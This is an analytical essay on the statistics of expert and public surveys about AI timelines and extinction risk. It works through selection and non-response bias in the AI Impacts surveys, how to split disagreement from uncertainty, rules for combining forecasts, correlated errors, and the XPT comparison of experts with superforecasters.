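AGI researchers may know something that others don't, which weakens this argument. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gap, and adds that its effect could go in either direction. If so, the gap isn't a firm upper limit on the bias from sorting. Expertise might make AGI researchers more cautious and push their dates later while sorting pulls them earlier, and the bias would then be larger than the visible gap. A better test would be to collect students' forecasts before they choose a specialism and again some years later. If the future AGI researchers already gave earlier dates as students, sorting contributes to the gap. If their dates moved only after they joined the field, they probably learned something there or adopted their colleagues' opinions.

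This bias is mostly harmless when comparing two surveys of AI researchers, since both have it. It matters when comparing AI researchers with economists or the public, or when judging whether the researchers' predicted date is right. For forecasts of harm, even the direction of the bias is unclear. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster might refuse to build it, or might become a safety researcher for that reason.

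Organisers can also introduce such sorting when they decide who gets which question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants rated the severity and likelihood only of risks in which they had expertise. People may well specialise in a risk because it alarms them, which would raise the ratings of every risk on the list. However, when the organisers asked the experts for their three greatest concerns, everyone could choose from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity. The organisers suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more to that person, or that the experts considered factors the severity scale leaves out.

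### Who is on the list

AI Impacts invites every author whose address it can find from six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR), so it can't favour people for their views. In 2022 it used only NeurIPS and ICML. Adding the other four in 2023 seems to have made little difference, because Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample.

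That is reassuring about the choice of conferences, but it doesn't cover people who publish at none of them, such as many researchers at the leading AI companies. If those researchers are a small part of the field, their absence can't change a result about AI researchers in general by much. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents to the fourth survey gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Suppose that researchers at the leading companies make up 5% of the field and that none of them are in the sample. The figure for the whole field would be 0.95 × 51% + 5% = 53.5% if all of them would have given at least 10%, and 48.5% if none of them would have. The survey still can't show what the people closest to the newest systems think.

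Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but these are no substitute for a survey. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews.

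The Forecasting Research Institute recruits the experts for LEAP itself. It can therefore include economists and technologists who would never appear in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference, but the results depend on whom it counts as an expert and how it mixes the professions. If economists expect slower progress than computer scientists, recruiting more economists will make the median forecast later even if no one changes their mind. AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes, whereas LEAP panelists agree to take surveys every month. People willing to do that are probably more interested in AI or forecasting than most of their colleagues, even before anyone drops out between waves.

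The institute reweights the answers of LEAP's public sample, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose graduates are 40% of the population but 60% of a sample. Each graduate's answer then has a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, and everyone else's has a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. This removes the imbalance in education, but it can't remove an imbalance in something that nobody measured. If people who follow AI news are more willing to join, for example, they will be overrepresented among both graduates and non-graduates. The method is harder to apply to experts because there is no census of AI experts to match.

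### Three groups on the risk of extinction

The list's effect is easiest to see in questions about extinction, where different groups give very different medians. The summit figure below comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, and the Harvard figure from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Group | When they answered | Median | How people came to be in the group |
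|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts' fourth survey | December 2024 | 10% | Published at one of six venues, then replied |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 25% | Attended the summit, then agreed to publication |
| Harvard audience, before the event | After October 2025 | 40–60% band | Chose to come to a public event |

Part of the difference may come from the wording and date of the surveys rather than from who answered. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit, and respondents could enter any number. The Harvard question differed in the ways already described, and the summit's organisers used their own questionnaire. On AI Impacts' general extinction question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. If researchers' answers kept rising, a survey of them in early 2026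 would have come closer to the summit's 25%.

The summit attendees do seem to come from one end of the researchers' range, though. At least half of them gave 25% or more, compared with 26% of AI Impacts' respondents. If both groups came from the same population, people who gave at least 25% would have been 2.8 times as likely as the rest to end up at the summit, since (0.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.74) = 2.8. This is not surprising for a meeting about threats to humanity's survival.

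AI researchers' answers also vary so widely that a selected group could have almost any median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Summit attendees have presumably thought about the subject more than most researchers have. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had given it more thought also gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. The survey can't show whether studying the arguments convinces people or whether people study them because they are already worried. The 25% figure may be quite an accurate description of what leaders of existential-risk work believe, and it misleads only when someone quotes it as the view of AI experts in general.

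Newspaper polls need the same care. The Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. The highest answers, 60 to 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at one university, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought too little is known to make an estimate. An average of the numbers would leave out the third group's opinion.

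The Cybernews poll's apparent agreement with AI Impacts' result could be a coincidence. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. But "catastrophe" can include far more than extinction or disempowerment. According to Playtech, Cybernews also accepted people whose only papers were preprints, which need not have passed peer review. The broader question may have raised Cybernews' figure while a less worried group of respondents lowered it by a similar amount.

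### When nine in ten don't answer

AI Impacts sent invitations for its fourth survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It then removed the 23% of answers that came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Presumably many of the unanswered invitations had also gone to the wrong people. If 23% of all the invitations did, about 15,300 went to eligible researchers, and their response rate was also 10%. It can't have been lower than 1,580 ÷ 19,874, or 8%.

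AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues compare this with an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%, although it had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts' response rate is therefore unremarkable, but that doesn't make its sample unbiased. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer think differently from those who don't, and the size of this bias can differ greatly between surveys with the same response rate.

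A large sample doesn't solve the problem either. The fourth survey had 1,489 answers across its three extinction questions, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, and the respondents were not a random sample of the list because they chose whether to take part.

Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey establishes very little about the whole list. Take a response rate of 10%, with 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% risk. If nobody else on the list gives that much, the share among everyone invited is

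0.1 × 0.51 = 5.1%

and if everybody else does, it is

0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 = 95.1%

The distance between the two limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer. For the general question in 2023, the response rate was 15% and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the limits are 7% and 92%. To bring them within 20 points of each other, AI Impacts would need answers from 80% of the list, more than five times its 2023 rate.

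The extremes of this range are not believable. The true share of researchers who give at least a 10% risk could be 5% only if all of them answered and only about one in 20 of the others did, which would mean the worried researchers replied 19 times as often. To narrow the range, we need evidence about how much the two groups' response rates could differ.

### Katja Grace's replies on the 2023 survey

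Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more eager to answer a survey about it. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from the 2023 survey, which had a very similar design to the other rounds.

Grace's first argument against self-selection is that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Few people can have signed up just to give an opinion on extinction, unless they recognised the survey or its organisers. A handful did, and wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is associated with warnings about AI. Every combination got a response rate of 8 or 9% before reminders. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment, but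 a strong effect of the organisers' reputation should have shown up.

However, even a vague invitation can't prevent people from deciding whether to respond based on their interest in the announced topic. Researchers who think the future of AI is very important may be more willing to answer questions about it than those who think such speculation is idle. The more interested researchers probably also give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, good and bad.

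AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, which gives people a reason to take part even if the subject bores them. Grace and colleagues report that payment increased participation. It may attract some people more than others, since $50 presumably means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer. That imbalance should have little effect on the risk figures, because seniority hardly affected the answers about extremely bad outcomes. Some people may still have refused because they disliked the subject or the organisers.

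Unworried people might also have started the survey and quit in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace's strongest evidence against this is that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. She also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who quit were the least worried and the next 5% skipped the second extinction question. The true medians for the two questions would then lie at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answer at both points is still 5%.

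The same defence is much weaker for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents finished. If the 202 who dropped out were the least worried, the median for all 738 would be the 167th-lowest of the 536 answers, or about the 31st percentile.

Even the 2023 completion rates don't cover people who never started the survey. Grace adds that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

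Her last argument is that the median risk of extinction or disempowerment would be the same without the people who have a long-standing interest in AI risk. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median was 5%, the same as for everyone.

This comparison still includes only people who responded. Among researchers who have hardly thought about AI risk, those who answer the survey may differ from those who delete the invitation. Equal medians can also hide differences elsewhere in the distribution. Because many people give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, two groups could both have a median of 5% but differ noticeably in the share who give at least 10%. The result also comes from 2023, so it can't be used to support the 10% median of the fourth survey.

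### How large the bias could be

The replies become more useful with a number attached to the suspicion. Suppose that a share q of everyone on the list gives at least a 10% risk, and that these people answer k times as often as the rest. Their share among respondents, p, is then

p = kq ÷ (kq + 1 − q)

We know p and want q, so we turn the formula round:

q = p ÷ (p + k(1 − p))

The overall response rate does not appear in the formula. With k = 2, a survey with a 60% response rate would be just as biased as one with 10%, although such a large difference in willingness is less likely when most people answer. The table applies the formula to the fourth survey, where p is 51%.

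| How often worried researchers answer, relative to others (k) | Share of everyone invited who give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 61% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 1.25 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 26% |

With a 10% response rate overall, k = 2 means that about 15% of the worried researchers answered and 7.5% of the others.

We can judge whether that is plausible partly by comparing response rates between groups that AI Impacts could identify. In 2023, women responded at 66% of the average rate. Since they made up about a tenth of the list, men were roughly 1.6 times as likely as women to respond. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Gaps of this size do occur, but gender is a fixed trait, whereas an opinion on extinction can affect participation only if people connect it with the survey or if it correlates with something else that affects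 participation.

The second route usually produces little bias. Suppose that 50% of men and 40% of women on the list give at least a 10% risk, making the true share 49%. With the response rates above, the share among respondents would be 49.3%. The error is small because women are a small part of the list and their opinions differ only moderately from men's. Some differences instead make the published figures too low. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher risks than others but were less likely to respond.

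We can test the more direct suspicions by assuming the worst about each fact in Grace's replies. We start with the 47% of respondents who gave at least 10% on the general question in 2023.

| Assumption | Share after correction | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| The 10.3% with a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines all gave at least 10%, and we remove them all | 41% | 1.3 |
| Everyone who looked at the questions and left would have given less than 10% | 40% | 1.3 |
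| A tenth of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and all would have given less than 10% | 43% | 1.2 |
| All three | 32% | 1.9 |

The first assumption is far too harsh, because people strongly interested in AI do belong in a survey of AI researchers, and some of them surely gave low numbers. The third relies on very thin evidence. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link for people to explain why they were declining, and only 12 did. Two objected to consequences they expected from such research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down. Grace's guess of around 10% is based on these responses.

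The value of k reaches nearly 2 only if three pessimistic assumptions hold at once. Those assumptions don't cover a mild selection effect across the whole list. For example, people who find the future of AI exciting or alarming might be more willing to answer, and this would not show up in completion rates or reasons for refusal.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) responded, and their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 2%. AI Impacts got 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference could come from the year, or from different people responding to different organisers. The gap is only three percentage points, and both numbers are small, but it shows that the 5% is slightly less stable than AI Impacts' own surveys make it look.

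Better estimates of k are possible. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If the higher payment brought in many more researchers and their answers were similar to everyone else's, the original sample was probably sound. AI Impacts could also compare people who replied to the first email with those who replied only after several reminders. The reminders roughly doubled the response in 2022, so the late group is large. If late respondents were less worried than early ones, the people who never replied might be less worried still.

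Until someone does this, a k between 1 and 1.5 seems a reasonable working range, and some claims based on the survey hold for more of that range than others. Portfolio's summary that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more is right only if k is almost exactly 1. The share falls below half, and the median below 10%, once worried researchers answer 4% more often than others (0.51 ÷ 0.49 = 1.04). The 5% median from 2023 holds for larger values of k. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, so the median would fall below 5% only if they answered about 1.4 times as often as the rest. The claim that a large minority of published AI researchers see at least a 10% risk would still hold at k = 2, where the share would be about a third.

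## Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Disagreement is the spread between different people's forecasts, and uncertainty is the spread within one person's own probability distribution. A panel's median alone doesn't show how large either one is. A median date of 2045 could reflect uncertainty without disagreement, if every member gives 2045 as the middle of a wide range and would not be surprised by 2030 or 2060. It could also reflect disagreement with little uncertainty, if a third of the members are nearly sure of 2030, a third of 2045 and a third of 2060.

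### Splitting the variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, allows us to add the two spreads together:

total variance = average variance within persons + variance between their means

Three experts might give forecasts with means of 2030, 2045 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecast has a variance of 10² = 100, so the average variance within forecasts is also 100. The means lie 15, 0 and 15 years from the overall mean of 2045, so the variance between them is (225 + 0 + 225) ÷ 3 = 150. The total variance is 250, giving a standard deviation of √250 ≈ 16 years, and disagreement accounts for 150 ÷ 250 = 60% of the variance.

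This total applies to a reader who has all three forecasts and no reason to prefer any of them. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, consider a similar case, a policymaker with several expert forecasts. If the reader learned which expert to trust, she could ignore the other two, and her variance would fall from 250 to 100. That would still leave a standard deviation of 10 years, which only new evidence about AI could reduce. New evidence might also bring the experts closer together, but they may interpret it differently. Sarma and colleagues found that people with the same data often reach different conclusions.

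*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies this formula to questions on which panelists gave a range as well as a middle estimate. Across those questions, 49% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The shares vary with the question and the year. For the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030. Uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. In standard deviations, uncertainty grew from 4.6 to 16 points and disagreement from 3.4 to 15. But disagreement doesn't always grow faster than uncertainty as forecasts look further ahead. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance for 2027 and 52% for 2040.

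Readers who have only quartiles can approximate this calculation. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, a width of 21 points. The median lower quartile was 9% and the median upper quartile 28%, so a typical expert's own range was about 19 points wide. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, we can compare the squares of these widths, which puts disagreement at 21² ÷ (21² + 19²) = 55% of the total variance. The Forecasting Research Institute's full calculation gives 47%. The shortcut shows that disagreement and individual uncertainty are both large, but not which is larger.

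The average can also hide big differences in how uncertain people are. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, measured uncertainty separately for each respondent to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found that it varied substantially. Suppose our three experts had standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 years. The average variance within persons would rise to (25 + 100 + 400) ÷ 3 = 175, and the share of disagreement would fall from 60% to 46%, though their central dates hadn't moved. The least certain expert alone would account for three-quarters of the variance within persons. This is a particular problem with AI dates, because some people give a small chance to centuries of delay, which adds a lot to the variance.

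Researchers can also divide disagreement by its causes. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they have different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. For example, two economists might both give rapid progress a 25% chance. If one thinks rapid progress would add 8 percentage points to annual growth and the other thinks it would add 2, the possibility adds 2 points to the first economist's expected growth and half a point to the second's. A surprising new AI model might change both economists' minds about the pace of progress but leave most of their disagreement in place.

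### Divided opinion behind a median

For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions between 18 August and 15 September 2025, including how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones. The median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, so "experts think it slightly more likely than not" would describe half the panel poorly.

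The variance formula also works for yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gives a probability p, the variance within that person is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Suppose three experts answer 30%, 60% and 81%. Their average is 57%, so the total variance is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. The average variance within persons is 0.201, which leaves 0.044, or 18% of the total, for disagreement. That share is small despite the wide range of answers because none of the three experts is close to certain. A reader who learned which expert to trust could move from 57% to 30% or 81%, but she still wouldn't know whether AI will succeed. If the experts had answered 2%, 60% and 98%, disagreement would make up about 63% of the variance.

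Summaries can also leave out what respondents thought their forecasts meant. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's fifth wave, which included a question about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

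Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to that description, pointing to a passage in the full report that the blog post omitted. In that passage, forecasters warn that the benchmark may make AI look better than it is because it uses a fixed human score from 2024, contains many data-rich questions and gives AI developers several attempts. One respondent noted that with enough tests, some system would pass by luck. For example, if a system has a 2% chance of passing one test by luck, its chance of at least one such pass in 100 independent tests is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

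Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in playing down the prospect that AI will match them. The passage it quotes from the report supports part of its complaint, because an early date on this benchmark need not reflect a high opinion of AI's judgment. But the blog post had also mentioned that people dispute the milestone's significance, and "bullish" is a fair description of the dates. The quoted passage attributes the doubts to forecasters in general, so it doesn't establish Good Judgment's stronger claim that superforecasters were among those who expressed them most explicitly. The company bases that claim on the report's analysis of written reasons and on quotations from individuals, without giving a count. One of the superforecasters it quotes even thought the benchmark was a very high bar for AI.

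### Combining many answers into one

In AI Impacts' fourth survey, the median estimate on the general question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 10%, but the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The mean is higher because a minority gave high estimates. No estimate in the lower half was above 10%, so the upper half must average at least 2 × 18.3 − 10 = 26.6%.

The apparent trend also depends on whether you use the median or the mean. The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, from the 16.2% that Kauk reports. Much of the doubling comes from people's preference for round numbers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% on the general question in 2023 and 51% across three versions of the question in 2024. When so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, a rise of a few percentage points in the share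 giving at least 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

A reader who trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean. Trusting them equally is like adopting the opinion of one picked at random, so her overall probability is the average of theirs. The median is safer when some answers may be careless, because a few extreme answers hardly move it.

Medians can also fail to add up to 100% when a question has several options. Suppose three experts divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%. Averages always add up to 100%, which is why *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports averages for its scenario questions and medians for most others.

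We can combine forecasts of dates by averaging either probabilities or years. To average probabilities, we pick a year and average the chance each person gives of arrival by then. To average years, we pick a probability, such as 50%, and average the years in which people's forecasts reach it. A third method is to take the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To do this, we multiply the odds of n people and take the nth root.

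The table applies these rules to the expert forecasts centred on 2030, 2045 and 2060, assuming each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years.

| Rule | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| Median of probabilities | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| Mean of years | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4% | 50% | 96% |

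All four rules give 2045 as the median, but their probabilities of arrival by 2030 range from 4% to 19%, a difference that matters to someone planning for early arrival. Averaging the years produces a curve with a standard deviation of only 10 years, which leaves out the disagreement between experts. Of the four, only the mean of probabilities keeps the full variance of 250.

In practice, averaging years often fails because years have no upper limit, so a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. Adamczewski shows this with AI Impacts' 2023 data on full automation of labor (FAOL). Among participants who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Taking the median of the years avoids the problem and gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities.

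The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness because it reacts strongly to probabilities near zero or one. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity helps if the person who says 0.1% has good reason to be so sure, but hurts if she is overconfident. AI Impacts' respondents gave answers of both 0% and 100%. A single 0% makes the result zero, and if anyone also answers 100%, the formula gives no result.

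One remedy is to limit extreme answers before combining them, for example by raising answers below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the AI Impacts probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when answers are limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too tight, since half the participants had to name the years in which the chance would reach 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to treat anything beyond those levels as untrustworthy.

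### AI Impacts' reanalysis of its timeline data

AI Impacts' survey page links to Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 results, which presents the same answers differently. It combines the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, with those about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations. The combined forecast reaches a 20% probability in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

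It also shows the range of individual forecasts. A quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 25% to 100%. A headline of "20% by 2048" therefore summarizes the views of people who nearly rule out full automation by then and people who think it more likely than not.

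Earlier graphs of the survey included a narrow band around the average curve. The band was a 95% confidence interval for the average, but casual readers may have taken it for the range of opinion. A confidence interval for an average narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. For example, if individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 1,714 answers has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole graph.

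Adamczewski merged the two milestones because he expected most people to remember a single date, whatever the survey published. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. He gave the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people had answered the one about HLMI.

Merging prevents that kind of selective quotation, but it mixes disagreement between people with the effect of which question they were asked. Suppose all the researchers thought alike and would say 2047 if asked about tasks and 2116 if asked about occupations. If half were asked each question, half the answers would be 34.5 years below the average and half 34.5 years above it. The standard deviation would be 34.5 years even though nobody disagreed. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call such opinions unstable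 rather than opposed, but replies that the earlier analyses had already merged two answer formats that also produced different dates. That is a fair defence of using a single headline curve, but the range for each question separately is a safer measure of disagreement.

The new curve also differs from the old ones because Adamczewski replaced the mean of probabilities with the median. On the original method, the forecast reaches 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL. A merged curve made by the same method would have to reach 80% between those dates, but his reaches it in 2103. On FAOL, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The mean stays between them as long as both are sizeable, while the median jumps towards whichever cluster holds more than half the people. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the switch is an improvement, and calls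 the mean a reasonable option.

He is much more confident about another change, to the curve that analysts draw through each person's three answers. The old method sometimes left out one of the answers. For a respondent who put the chance at 90% after 150 years, the old curve gave 99.98%. The correction hardly affects the combined dates, but it matters for measuring uncertainty within persons, because the old curve made this respondent look far more certain than she was.

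### Many answers, little independent evidence

If people's errors are unrelated, averaging a large survey cancels most of them out. Suppose each researcher's date has an error with a standard deviation of 15 years. The average of 1,580 such dates would have a standard error of about 15 ÷ √1,580 = 0.4 years, which is implausibly small for a forecast of AGI. Averaging doesn't remove errors that researchers share, and they read the same papers, use the same AI systems and may all overlook the same obstacle.

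Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If each person's error has a variance of σ², the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With unrelated errors it would be σ² ÷ n. So n people with correlated errors are worth as much as a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

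If the errors of 1,580 people have a correlation of 0.2, their average is as precise as the average of about 5 independent answers (1,580 ÷ (1 + 1,579 × 0.2) ≈ 5). The error of the average is then 6.7 years, instead of the 0.4 years expected with independent errors.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 100 people | Effective number, 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,580 |
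| 0.01 | 50 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people take part, the effective number of respondents can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice between two people, limits the effective number to 100, which removes most of the benefit of a large survey.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. An analyst can't estimate r from the answers to one question, because the spread between the dates would be the same if they were all ten years too early. Estimating r takes many resolved questions, which show whether people tend to miss in the same direction. Errors can be correlated even when people disagree widely. In the example above, the shared error has a variance of 0.2 × 225 = 45, and the other 180 appears as disagreement, with a standard deviation of about 13 years between people.

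A large sample is still useful for finding out what researchers think, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't. But the effective number matters for judging whether researchers are right.

Surveys of language models are an extreme case. In November 2026, Kauk asked general-purpose language models AI Impacts' 2023 question on extinction, using every reasoning setting they offered. Running each of the 666 combinations of model and setting five times produced 3,220 valid answers. Many of these are repeat answers from the same models, and different models learn from overlapping text, which probably includes reports of AI Impacts' results. The 10% in the study's title is therefore weak support for the researchers' median of 10%, even though the study's sample is twice as large.

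Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and argue that their shared move towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. But people who trade in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and the release of a striking AI system affects everyone. If the errors of each pair of methods correlate at 0.5, the three methods count as only 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. The move towards earlier dates may still be correct, since the news behind it may be good evidence, but that news shouldn't be counted three times.

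The best way to combine forecasts also depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that pooling may not be the most accurate method and cites Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed that pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters each start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Their average is 80%, but a reader who knows that the evidence is separate should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had found the same evidence, 80% would be right. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the reader has to look at the forecasters' reasons, which LEAP collects along with their answers.

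For the same reason, adding a second group with different blind spots can reduce error more than enlarging the first group. Surveying another 1,580 researchers from the same conferences would leave the error of the average at 6.7 years. Adding an equally large group whose errors were just as correlated with one another, but unrelated to the researchers' errors, would cut the error of the combined average to 4.7 years.

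## Comparing experts, superforecasters and the public

News about AI forecasts often compares groups, such as experts and superforecasters. The way organisers choose each group can produce a gap between their forecasts even when both groups know equally much about AI, so a gap doesn't necessarily come from what the experts know. The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, is a good first example because its two groups answered the same questions over the same months and debated each other, but their forecasts still ended far apart.

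### What the XPT asked and found

FRI has published conflicting counts of the superforecasters and experts among the tournament's 169 participants. One summary gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the full report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, plus 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity.

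Ezra Karger of FRI described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then revised theirs in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all fields. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

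FRI could not reward forecasters for correctly predicting human extinction, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also guessed what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those whose guesses were most accurate scored highest.

A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table's all-cause rows include every expert, while the AI and nuclear rows include only specialists in the relevant field.

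| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

These rows are easy to mix up. Later in the same interview, Karger recalls the gap on AI extinction as 6% against 1%, but those figures are for extinction from all causes, and the AI specialists' figure for extinction from AI was 3%.

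How large a disagreement looks also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points. As a ratio, their disagreement about extinction is almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. The difference in points looks small for nuclear war only because both groups think extinction from nuclear war is very unlikely.

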